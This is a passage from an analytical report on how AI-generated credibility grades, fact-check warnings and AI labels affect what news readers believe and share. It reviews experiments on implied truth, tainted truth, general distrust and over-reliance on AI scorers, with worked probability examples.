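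Sharing may be easier to change than reading because it is public, and someone who posts a story with a warning on it risks embarrassment. Aslett and colleagues raise this as a possible reason their results differ from those of experiments on sharing.

Surveys may also make interventions in general look effective. *Combating misinformation*, a test of nine interventions on 33,233 US participants, found that a wide variety of them improved discernment. There may be many good ways to fight misinformation, or almost any reminder about accuracy may help people who are about to answer questions about headlines. If the second explanation is right, survey results are little help in choosing which intervention to put in a browser.

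### What to expect from a visible AI grade

The effect depends on whether the AI grades claims or outlets. If it puts a prominent, correct warning on a false claim, readers who see the warning will probably believe and share the claim less. The effect should be smaller among people who distrust the scorer. If the AI rates outlets and shows a small number or symbol beside each link, the average reader's news diet will probably change very little.

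Suppose a browser maker switched on accurate AI outlet grades for 1,000 people like those in the NewsGuard experiment. More than 650 of them would have visited no unreliable site in the previous two to three weeks. Most of the possible benefit would go to the fewer than 120 who get at least 5 percent of their news from such sites. If the grades came in an optional extension, many of those people might never install it.

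The effects of article grades are the hardest to predict, and these grades are also the most novel thing AI scorers offer. A misleading headline from a respected newspaper would have carried a green shield in 2020, so the NewsGuard experiment doesn't show what would happen if an AI flagged that headline. The potential benefit is larger than for outlet grades because far more people read respected newspapers than read the outlets that get low grades. But an article grade is usually less specific than a claim warning, and readers may find it harder to interpret.

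Several steps between the experiments and a working AI grade are still untested in the studies above.

| Assumption | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A prominent warning on a false claim reduces belief and sharing in surveys | Well tested |
| The warning works as well when an AI issues it | Mixed survey evidence on who should issue warnings, according to *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) |
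| Heavy consumers of unreliable news improve their diets when they see outlet grades | Suggestive, from one unplanned analysis |
| Readers respond to an article score such as 62 out of 100 as they would to the word "false" | Untested |
| Readers still notice grades after months of seeing one on every article | Untested; the NewsGuard treatment lasted three to four weeks |
| A grade beside a source in a chatbot's answer changes how far people believe the answer | Untested |
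| Grades help even when a substantial share of them are wrong | Untested; the warnings in Martel and Rand's experiments were on false headlines |

The last assumption is especially doubtful for current AI scorers. GPT-5.4 rejected about a third of the true or mostly true PolitiFact claims in the August 2026 test. If readers respond to its warnings as strongly as they do to fact-checkers' warnings, they will also believe and share fewer true stories.

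## Implied truth, tainted truth and general distrust

Warnings can also change what people believe about stories that are true or that nobody has checked. The implied truth effect occurs when people believe stories without a warning more because other stories carry one. The tainted truth effect occurs when a mistaken or general warning makes people believe true stories less. General distrust occurs when people believe news as a whole less, including stories that no warning mentioned.

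Suppose a scorer puts a warning on a vaccine hoax. A reader who then believes a hoax about a bank because it has no warning shows the implied truth effect. If the scorer mistakenly flags an accurate report of a vaccine recall and the reader rejects it, that is the tainted truth effect. A reader who decides that no health news deserves belief shows general distrust. Implied truth raises belief in unmarked stories and general distrust lowers it, so when an experiment finds no change in that belief, the two effects could be canceling out.

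### What a missing warning implies

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, used a model to show that a perfectly rational reader should believe unmarked headlines more. The reader starts with three estimates: the chance that a headline is true (p), the chance that a fact-checker has examined it (c) and the chance that a fact-checker who examines it gets it wrong (e). A true headline then escapes a warning with probability 1 − ce, and a false one with probability 1 − c(1 − e). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

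chance that an unmarked headline is true = p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

When fact-checkers are right more often than wrong, they are more likely to put a warning on a false headline than on a true one, so a headline without a warning is more likely to be true than the average headline.

If half of 100 headlines are false, a checker who flags 60 percent of the false ones and none of the true ones issues 30 warnings. Of the 70 unmarked headlines, 50 are true, so the chance that an unmarked headline is true rises from 50 to 71 percent. If the checker instead examines 60 percent of all headlines and misjudges one in ten of those, the chance rises to 67 percent.

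If the checker makes one mistake in ten, a headline with a warning has a 10 percent chance of being true, whether the checker examined 60 percent of the headlines or 6 percent. But the meaning of a missing warning depends almost entirely on this coverage, as the same 100 headlines show if the checker makes no mistakes.

| Share of false headlines flagged | Unmarked headlines | True ones among them | Chance that an unmarked headline is true |
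| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 53% |
| 60% | 70 | 50 | 71% |
| 90% | 55 | 50 | 91% |

A reader who knows what share of false headlines the checker flags can safely treat unmarked headlines as more likely to be true. If that share is 60 percent, the reader's average belief in the 50 false headlines falls from 50 to 29 percent, even though belief in the 20 unmarked ones rises. Readers who overestimate the share can end up more misinformed than they were before the warnings. If the checker flags only 10 percent of the false headlines and the reader assumes 60 percent, the reader gives every unmarked headline a 71 percent chance of being true, when the correct figure is 53. Average belief in the false headlines then rises from 50 to 64 percent. Discernment still improves by 7 points because belief in true headlines rises even more, so a study that measures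 only discernment could miss this harm.

### Two experiments with headlines

Pennycook and colleagues tested the model on 5,271 Americans in the summer of 2017. Each participant rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines formatted as Facebook posts. For a random group, six of the false headlines carried Facebook's tag at the time, which marked a story as disputed by third-party fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.220 in the control group. In the group that saw tags, tagged false headlines scored 0.187 and untagged ones 0.229. True headlines, which were never tagged, scored 0.530 in the control group and 0.542 in the group that saw tags.

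The implied truth effect was real but tiny, much smaller than the model would justify. In the group that saw tags, 12 of the 18 untagged headlines were true, so a reader who knew the design should have raised their estimate of the chance that an untagged headline was true from 50 to 67 percent. Many participants may not have noticed the small tag or understood it. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5 percent said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

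The second experiment, in February 2019, used a much more noticeable warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants had all said they were willing to share political content on social media. They read in the instructions that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75 percent of the headlines. Participants said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

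| Share who would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False headline, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headline, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, a stamp lowered willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 points, and the absence of one raised it by 6.4. If these effects stayed the same at any level of coverage, warnings would increase total sharing of false headlines whenever fact-checkers flagged fewer than about 32 percent of them. The break-even point is closer to 21 percent when calculated from the first experiment's accuracy ratings.

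Warnings don't necessarily backfire in practice, even though real fact-checkers probably catch far less than either figure. Participants in the second experiment had good reason to trust unstamped headlines because 16 of the 20 they saw were true. As Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge, people who know that fact-checkers examine very little should infer much less from a missing warning. The break-even figures therefore apply to readers who greatly overestimate coverage, and nobody has measured how common such readers are on a real platform.

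Delays in tagging make the problem worse. According to a leaked email from 2017, Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. Meanwhile, the story circulated untagged beside tagged ones while readers were forming their first impressions. Fact-checkers also tend to reserve warnings for outright fabrications, so articles that mislead with true facts may benefit from having no warning.

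An independent test of the same effect, run slightly before Pennycook's first experiment, was inconclusive. In May 2017, Clayton, Blair and colleagues showed participants six false and three true headlines, with tags on four of the false ones (*Real Solutions for Fake News?*). On a four-point scale, belief in the untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 when the tags read "Disputed" and by 0.04 when they read "Rated false". Neither increase was statistically significant, but both are close to the 0.03 reported in an early version of Pennycook's paper. The margins of error, roughly 0.1 either way, are too wide to confirm or rule out an effect that small.

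### Marking true stories as well

Based on the model, a possible remedy is for fact-checkers to also mark the stories they find true, so that an unmarked story is one they haven't examined. In the second experiment, adding "TRUE" stamps left eight of the 32 headlines unstamped, four true and four false, so a missing stamp no longer indicated whether a headline was true. The share of participants who thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38 to 16 percent, and the implied truth effect disappeared.

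However, marking some headlines as verified reduced willingness to share unstamped true headlines to 35.2 percent, 5.7 points lower than when no headline had a stamp. The model predicts no change, so something other than belief probably contributed to the drop. Participants may have worried about looking careless if they shared an unverified story while verified ones were available.

At 75 percent coverage, using both "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps did more good than harm. Averaged over stamped and unstamped headlines, willingness to share false ones was 17 percent with both stamps, compared with 21 percent with "FALSE" stamps alone. Willingness to share true ones was 43 percent with both stamps and 44 percent with "FALSE" stamps alone. The balance could change at low coverage. If fact-checkers examined only a tenth of the headlines and people responded to the stamps in the same way, willingness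 to share true headlines would fall from 41 to about 36 percent. Most of that loss would fall on accurate publishers that fact-checkers had not yet checked, such as a new local site.

### When an AI grades everything

An AI scorer can grade every story within minutes, so readers no longer have to guess whether a story has been checked. But a passing grade explicitly gives the endorsement that a missing warning only implied. In the second experiment, true headlines with no stamp gained 3.6 points when shown beside headlines marked "FALSE", and true headlines marked "TRUE" gained 5.1 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many readers may treat "no problems found" as "true".

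Whether the grades deserve that confidence depends on the base rate, the share of items that are false. Suppose an AI grades 2,000 items, 5 percent of them false, and flags 90 percent of the false items and 5 percent of the true ones. It flags 90 of the 100 false items and 95 of the 1,900 true ones, so 51 percent of its warnings are wrong. The same AI would look much better on a test set in which half the items were false.

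| Share of items that are false | False items flagged | True items flagged | Share of warnings that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18 | 99 | 85% |
| 5% | 90 | 95 | 51% |
| 20% | 360 | 80 | 18% |
| 50% | 900 | 50 | 5% |

If 5 percent of items are false, the scorer can wrongly flag only about one true item in 190 for nine in ten of its warnings to be correct. In the PolitiFact test, GPT-5.4 rejected one in three true items.

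A scorer could issue fewer wrong warnings by flagging only the items it rates most likely to be false, but it would then give passing grades to more false items. Human fact-checkers face less of a dilemma because they can leave a doubtful story unmarked. An AI scorer could grade such a story "unconfirmed", but readers would then have to work out what that grade meant.

In the example with 5 percent false items, a passing grade is much more reliable than a warning. Only 10 of the 1,815 items that pass are false, so a pass raises the chance that an item is true from 95 to 99.4 percent. But this average can hide poor performance on a particular type of story. Suppose 20 of 100 articles on some subject mislead by omission, and the scorer flags only two of them and none of the fair ones. Of the 98 articles that pass, 18 are misleading. A reader who assumes that the scorer catches 90 percent of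 misleading articles, as it does with plain falsehoods, would expect only 2 to pass. That assumption is the same mistake as overestimating a fact-checker's coverage, and it is harder to notice because every article has a grade.

### When warnings fall on true news

The tainted truth effect comes from research on eyewitness memory. Witnesses who hear that a later account of an event contains errors sometimes overcorrect and reject accurate details too. An online experiment in April 2017 tested whether the same happens with political news. The 434 US participants in the analysis watched a four-minute video of speeches in the House of Representatives, then read a made-up news article about it. The article was accurate, vague, or changed in 11 details. Half the readers of each version then saw a warning that the article contained inaccurate information. Everyone took a 20-question test on the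 video.

For people who had read the accurate article, the warning was wrong. It lowered their average score on nine of the questions from about 76 to 68 percent. On the other eleven, the drop was about 5 points and not statistically significant. The warning also raised how often they said that none of the listed answers was correct, from 7 to 15 percent of the time. They still did better than people who had read the vague article, who scored 59 percent, so the mistaken warning removed only part of the benefit of accurate news.

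This is moderate evidence at best. Only one of three tests for a tainted truth effect on memory was statistically significant, and the study excluded 115 of its original 549 participants, mostly because of technical problems or because they had barely looked at the article. The effect on the article's reputation was clearer, as the warning made people rate it as less credible whether or not it contained errors.

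General warnings are not about particular stories, so they also apply to true ones. Clayton and colleagues showed some participants general advice on spotting misleading articles, modelled on a notice that Facebook had put at the top of its news feed. When no headline had a tag, the advice lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 on a four-point scale and belief in false ones by 0.08. The difference between these effects is within the margin of error, but nothing suggests that the advice helped participants tell true headlines from false ones. "Rated false" tags on particular headlines lowered belief in those headlines by 0.34 and did not measurably affect belief in true ones.

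Among participants who saw "Rated false" tags, the general warning no longer reduced belief in true headlines. The tags may have shown people which headlines to doubt. If so, an AI scorer should do less damage by pointing to a specific false sentence than by attaching a vague caution to a whole article. The experiment did not compare these, however, and a specific warning on a true sentence would still make readers doubt it.

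### General distrust

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested whether efforts against misinformation lower belief in true claims that those efforts never mention. The experiment, run in 2022, had 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each treatment group saw two mock Facebook posts containing either fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Everyone, including a control group, then rated three true and two false claims on a four-point scale.

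Most of the posts reduced belief in true claims in the United States and Poland. In Hong Kong the effects were not statistically significant, possibly because the participants there were younger. The researchers also wrote a milder version of each type of post, for example a fact-check that focused on the claim instead of the politician who made it. These versions did not clearly do better than the usual ones.

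In the United States, both versions of the fact-check improved discernment, while the tips and the news coverage did not. The version that named the politician lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and belief in true ones by 0.11. In Poland, no treatment improved discernment, and news coverage of misinformation worsened it when the coverage left out how rare misinformation is.

Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small loss of belief in true news can outweigh a larger loss of belief in falsehoods, because people see much more true news. If the fact-check that named the politician affected true and false items as much as it did in their American data, then in a feed of 95 true items and 5 false ones, the total loss of belief in the true items would be nearly six times the total loss in the false ones. But adding up small changes may exaggerate the harm. A shift of 0.11 on a four-point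 scale may not change what anyone does, whereas a single false belief about a medicine can be dangerous.

Both the benefits and the harm had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later. An AI scorer that marks stories every day would keep renewing its effects, and the experiment can't show whether distrust would then build up or readers would stop noticing the marks. The NewsGuard field experiment is more reassuring, since three to four weeks of source ratings did not measurably change trust in the media. But its participants read few unreliable sites and probably saw few low ratings. In the example with 5 percent false items, the AI would flag 185 of 2,000 items when only 100 are false, so readers who believed every warning would think false news was almost twice as common as it is.

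Studies disagree about whether fact-checks cause distrust. PsyPost's *study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* describes an experiment in which warnings about misinformation made factual news seem less credible but fact-checks did not. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, raises the possibility that some of the distrust comes from experimental design, specifically the mix of true and false items that participants see. In the survey by Clayton and colleagues, two-thirds of the headlines were false, so participants had good reason to become more suspicious. The same suspicion would be a mistake in a feed where 95 percent of the items are true.

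### Labels on AI-made images

Readers can treat labels that mark images as AI-generated as trust grades, even though the labels do not grade truth, since an AI-made image can illustrate an accurate report and a real photograph can accompany a lie. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Twelve posts had AI-made images and twelve had human-made ones, and each set contained six true claims and six false ones. A control group saw no labels. The other participants saw labels on the AI-made images, but for some of these participants, a third of the posts had the wrong label or lacked one they should have had.

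The labels slightly reduced belief in false claims with AI-made images. Participants correctly rejected those claims 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it did not. But the labels also reduced belief in true claims with AI-made images and increased belief in false claims with human-made images. Overall, participants were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.47 without them on a standard measure where zero means guessing. That difference only just reached statistical significance.

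The higher belief in false claims with human-made images looks like implied truth, but here the inference was mistaken. In the headline experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, unmarked items were more likely to be true. In this experiment, exactly half the claims were true with either kind of image, so correct labels gave no information about whether a claim was true. Participants followed the labels anyway, even when the labels were wrong. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that labels draw attention to AI-made fakes and away from older tricks such as using a real photograph out of context. Either way, readers may misread other labels that don't measure truth, for instance by taking a "Center" rating for political lean as a sign of accuracy.

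The finding may not apply to text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with labeled headlines, by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, found no such increase in belief. Even the direct effect of AI labels is uncertain. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* cites several experiments in which labels lowered perceived accuracy or quality and others in which they had no significant effect.

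On real platforms, a missing AI label is also weak evidence that an image is authentic. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which the platforms labelled 61 percent of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin. They labelled only 33 percent of the deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) that experts had identified. Suppose 10 of every 100 images about a war are deepfakes, and the platform labels a third of them and no genuine images. About 7 of the 97 unlabelled images would still be deepfakes, so a missing label would lower the chance of a deepfake only from 10 to about 7 percent.

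## Reliance on the scorer, including when it is wrong

In the experiment on AI-made images, participants followed labels even when the labels were wrong. Over-reliance means following a scorer when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct grade and keeping a wrong opinion. Reliance is warranted if the reader has good reason to think the scorer is more likely than the reader to be right about items of that kind. Even warranted reliance leads to some mistakes, because a very good scorer is still sometimes wrong.

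People can rely on language models too much or too little. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites studies in which people who looked things up with a language model were worse at spotting incorrect information than people who used a search engine. It also cites evidence that people who distrusted a model's advice missed out on improvements.

### What following a scorer does to accuracy

Suppose a reader who judges 65 percent of headlines correctly without help follows a scorer's verdict 70 percent of the time. If the scorer is right about 85 percent of headlines, the reader's accuracy rises to 79 percent (0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 65). If the scorer is right about only 50 percent, the reader's accuracy falls to 54.5 percent, which is worse than having no scorer. In general, with reader accuracy r, scorer accuracy s and a share f of verdicts followed:

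change in the reader's accuracy = f × (s − r)

The more often readers follow a scorer, the more they gain if it is good and lose if it is bad. If the reader's and scorer's mistakes are unrelated, the errors over 400 headlines break down as follows.

| Cause of the reader's mistake | Scorer right 85% of the time | Scorer right 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-reliance | 27 | 91 |
| Under-reliance | 36 | 21 |
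| Reader and scorer both wrong | 21 | 70 |
| Total | 84 | 182 |

The reader loses more by ignoring the good scorer than by trusting it. The calculation assumes that the reader follows the scorer equally often whether it is right or wrong. A reader who could sense when the scorer was wrong would do better in both cases.

### How strongly AI labels move readers

In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw no labels, a second saw Ground News's political bias labels, and a third saw those labels reversed. The fourth saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate.

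Participants' ratings closely tracked ChatGPT's labels across the political spectrum, although liberals reacted most strongly to negative labels. The Ground News labels had much less influence on conservatives than on liberals and moderates. ChatGPT's labels had less effect on highly educated people and on frequent social media users.

The Ground News labels raised the average accuracy rating the most, although the paper's title suggests that AI had more influence than an established rating service. ChatGPT's labels raised ratings of some headlines and lowered ratings of others, so an average understates their influence. Ground News classifies political lean, which gives readers no direct reason to think a headline more accurate, and even the reversed labels raised the average rating above that of the group without labels. The mere presence of a label may therefore make a headline look more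 credible.

A weakness of the comparison between ChatGPT's labels is that each label appeared on different headlines, and people might have doubted the "inaccurate" ones anyway. Hoq and colleagues say that further models support the effect in both directions, but they don't publish those results. They also don't report how often ChatGPT was right, so the experiment shows that people follow AI labels but not whether following them helps.

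An earlier experiment did compare the AI's verdicts with the truth. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In each group, some people saw no fact-checks, some always saw a check by ChatGPT 3.5, some could click to see ChatGPT's check, and some saw a check written by a person.

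ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but its checks did not improve people's discernment between true and false headlines. Among people who always saw the checks, discernment in belief was 4.5 points lower than in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The checks also had two harmful effects that this average does not show.

| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief |
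| --- | --- | --- |
| True, called true | 3 | Not significant |
| True, unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True, called false | 4 | Down 12.8 points |
| False, called false | 18 | Not significant |
| False, unsure | 2 | Up 9.1 points |

The two harmful effects involved only six headlines but account for about three-quarters of the 4.5-point drop. The increase for "unsure" verdicts is based on two false headlines, so it needs a larger test. If the increase holds up, it is a problem for scorers that answer "unconfirmed" when they lack evidence, because some readers may take that answer as mild support.

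Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points in belief and 9 in sharing, mostly because participants believed and shared more of the true headlines. These results do not show that readers prefer human fact-checkers, because the human checks were always correct, began with a clear verdict and mentioned the publisher's reputation, and the researchers collected participants' answers to them a year later. ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, so its checks could help readers far less. A newer model that gives more definite verdicts could help more, but it would also do more harm whenever it wrongly rejected a true story.

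When participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's check, they opened it for slightly more than half the headlines. About half the participants opened nearly all the checks, and the rest opened only a few. Belief in false headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false was 29 points higher when people opened the check than when they did not. The checks probably didn't cause this. People may look up a headline because they already believe it, then keep believing it whatever the check says. Either way, an optional check seems unlikely to reach the readers who most need to change their minds.

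### Noticing when the scorer is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell a good AI adviser from a bad one. The study used reasoning questions rather than news stories. Each student participant answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot running on GPT-4.5.

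In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. The researchers chose a question the student had been unsure about and recorded whether the student switched answers. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but received no feedback in a second.

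| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students received no feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The students said afterwards that the accurate chatbot had made fewer errors, but this did not affect how often they followed it. Trust also started high. Students who received feedback lost trust in a bad chatbot, while those who received none did not need to see a good record before following one.

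Like the students without feedback, readers of trust grades seldom find out whether a grade was right, for example when an article about a trade deal gets a low one. However, these percentages are probably too high for ordinary grades, because a grade is less persuasive than a chatbot instructed to win an argument.

The students did better on subjects they felt sure about. In the first conversation, about a question they had answered with high confidence, the chatbot changed their minds 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent of the time when it was wrong. If the reader in the earlier example followed the scorer that is right half the time at these rates, the reader's accuracy would be 61 percent. That is better than the 54.5 percent calculated above but still below the 65 percent the reader achieves alone. On the fifth question, where students had been unsure, the chatbot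 was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. The assumption that readers follow a scorer as often when it is wrong as when it is right therefore seems realistic for subjects they know little about, which are also the subjects they most want help with.

### What explanations add

A scorer that gives its reasons ought to be easier to check. Horne, Nevo and colleagues (2019), in *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles*, tested this with 654 people, who rated articles for reliability and bias on ten-point scales. One group saw only the text. Another also saw an AI's estimate of how likely the article was to be reliable or biased. A third saw the text, the estimate and the textual features it was based on, such as emotional tone, with highlighted examples.

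Both versions of the AI raised ratings of reliable articles. For unreliable articles, the average rating was 5.0 with the text alone, 4.8 with the bare estimate and 3.8 with the explanation. Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. It also helped people recognise biased articles, but not unbiased ones, perhaps because unbiased articles have no loaded words for software to highlight.

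The benefits varied between readers. People who often shared news on social media gave unreliable articles an average rating of 6.25 without help and 4.25 with the explained estimate, while the averages for people who never shared news were 4.5 and 3.75. The sharers improved more but were still less accurate. Among people who never read news, the bare estimate seems to have made ratings of reliable articles less accurate, with an average of 5.6 compared with 6.4 without it. These averages come from small subgroups, so they are only suggestive.

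The AI was right about every article in the experiment. Its explanations made people follow it more closely, but the experiment could not show whether they would have the same effect when it was wrong.

A third experiment by Jones and colleagues, with 420 students, suggests that they would. This time the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the chatbot, while others saw only a one-line message stating its answer. Of the students who had the conversation, 42 percent gave up their correct answer, compared with 17 percent of those who saw only the message. Explanations seem to make a scorer more persuasive, whether or not it is right. They help readers catch errors only if readers can check the reasons themselves, as when a quotation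 doesn't appear in the cited document.

### Learning to judge or learning to defer

Over-reliance would matter less if using a scorer taught people to judge news for themselves. The makers of the University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector surveyed 150 news consumers before and after they tried it. Beforehand, about a quarter didn't know the Wall Street Journal, and the rest split almost evenly over whether its economic coverage was pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. Afterwards, 101 of the 150 called the coverage neutral, which was the tool's answer.

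Wang and colleagues count this as a correction, but respondents had looked up the answer only minutes earlier, and the tool defined which answer was correct. Respondents' general views about bias in the news did not change significantly. Learning that AI had produced the labels did not lower their trust on average, and learning that people checked samples of the labels raised it. The 13 media experts the researchers interviewed were more sceptical, and several wanted to see the labelled articles before they trusted the tool.

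Removing the labels is a better test of learning. In *Enhancing Media Literacy*, Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 470 people rate 23 sentences for bias. One group saw labels based on expert judgements, another saw labels from an AI model, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated another 23 sentences, on new topics and without labels. On these, people who had seen the expert labels did better than the control group. The AI labels had a slightly smaller effect, which was not quite statistically significant.

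The control group also improved with practice, so part of the learning came just from thinking about bias. The comparison also favours the expert labels, because participants were scored on their agreement with the same group of experts whose labels some of them had just studied. Those experts often disagreed with one another (their agreement score was 0.40, where 1 is perfect), so some participants may have learned the experts' taste as well as how to spot bias.

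In a second experiment, 846 people compared articles about the Kyle Rittenhouse trial, then looked for biased passages in an unmarked article about the James Webb telescope. People did better if the first articles had biased phrases underlined. They did slightly worse if those articles had markings on words typical of the left or right, perhaps because the markings drew attention to politics and away from slanted language. Spinde and colleagues tested people straight after the training, so they did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

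Regular use of an AI checker could also weaken people's own ability to judge news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged whether pictures with headlines were real news or AI-generated, discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

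The evidence that this decline reflects a loss of skill is weak. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or harder items could explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. If people had lost the skill, this drop should have been about as large as the larger decline. Tiredness, or a habit of waiting for the chatbot's answer, fits the pattern better.

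The study provides firmer evidence that people didn't learn. After four weeks of conversations with an accurate chatbot, participants were not measurably better at judging items on their own, although some said it had taught them to spot fakes. Rani and colleagues had removed the items that the chatbot misjudged, so deferring to it was always right and people had little reason to practise. People did better alone after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, but this link was only just significant and was one of many tested, so it may be due to chance.

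### Answers from AI search

Readers who see a trust grade can still judge the article themselves, but those who rely on an AI search answer also accept the system's choice of sources and the way it combined them. According to the Pew Research Center, NewsGuard launched a chatbot in 2026 that uses only sources NewsGuard rates as reliable. In a 2025 Pew survey, 9 percent of US adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes. Among people who got any news from chatbots, only 24 percent found it easy to tell what was true.

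Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, studied reliance on AI answers by having 90 people choose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One condition used a conventional search engine and the other used a tool based on GPT-3.5. In the last of five tasks, the researchers included a Toyota whose cargo space the AI tended to get wrong because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down.

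People using the AI tool finished faster and were more satisfied than those using a search engine. Their choices were about as accurate when the AI was right, but many followed it when it was wrong. In a second experiment, highlighting potentially incorrect information in colour made people much more likely to spot the errors. This result is encouraging, but such highlighting requires a system that can identify which of its statements are doubtful. The reliability of a news source is also harder to look up than a car's cargo space, so over-reliance could be worse with news.

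Citations let readers check an answer, but they can also increase trust when readers don't check them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large experiment in which reference links made people trust AI answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented. The effect was larger among people with less education and those who worked outside technology.

Most people don't open the links. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis from July 2025 in which Google users clicked on a conventional result in 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits without one. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of questions that produce summaries. Readers who don't open a source can't discover that it doesn't support the answer. A score beside the link could make this worse, because a high score for a respected newspaper might reassure readers about a claim the newspaper never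 made.

### When deferring is rational

Deferring to a better judge is often sensible. Patients follow doctors whose reasoning they can't check, and the reader in the first example would be right 85 percent of the time by always following the good scorer, but 79 percent of the time by following it in 70 percent of cases. Pointing to cases where that reader followed the scorer and was wrong doesn't show that the reader should have done anything differently. This argument is sound if the reader knows that the scorer is the better judge, but that is harder to know than it seems.

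A scorer's average accuracy isn't enough to decide when to rely on it, because readers judge some topics better than others. Suppose a nurse is right about 90 percent of health stories. If she defers on 70 percent of them to a scorer that is right 85 percent of the time, her accuracy falls to 86.5 percent. She should trust her own judgment on health, unless the scorer is unusually good on that topic, and follow the scorer on trade policy, which she knows less about.

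Whether a reader should follow a scorer also depends on the mix of true and false items. In a feed of 95 true items and 5 false ones, a reader who believes everything judges 95 percent of items correctly. A scorer that correctly classifies 85 percent of true items and 85 percent of false ones would reject about 4 false items but also about 14 true ones, so following it would make this reader less accurate. Following it would make sense only if believing a false item did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a true one.

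Readers also need to know how far to trust their own confidence. When the reader and the scorer in the first example disagree, the scorer is right 75 percent of the time, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. But if the reader has strong evidence on a particular story and would be right 90 percent of the time in such cases, the scorer is right in only 39 percent of disagreements, and the reader should keep their own judgment.

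That works only if feeling sure is a good guide to being right. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments got only 49 percent of the original questions right and were sometimes very confident of wrong answers. Many of those who abandoned a correct answer for the chatbot's were therefore behaving reasonably, since they had good reason to expect a chatbot to do better on physics puzzles. It is much harder to defend the students who had just learned that the chatbot was wrong four times in a row and still followed it 61 percent of the time, when guessing would have produced about 40 percent.

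Finally, the reader needs evidence of how accurate the scorer has been. To confirm that a scorer is right 85 percent of the time rather than 65, a reader would have to check about 30 of its verdicts against independent evidence, and repeat this for each subject where its accuracy might differ. Hardly anyone will do that, so most readers must depend on other people's tests. Those tests give readers some reason to defer to the scorer on well-known outlets and familiar claims, but very little on a new local site or a story that broke this morning.

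A good record can also mislead if the scorer changes. In the third experiment, a chatbot gave four right answers and then a wrong one. The wrong answer talked 67 percent of students out of a correct answer when they had seen feedback confirming the chatbot's record, compared with 38 percent when they had not. The feedback gave students good reason to trust the chatbot, which made its wrong answer more persuasive.

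## Shared errors and outlets that adapt to the scorer

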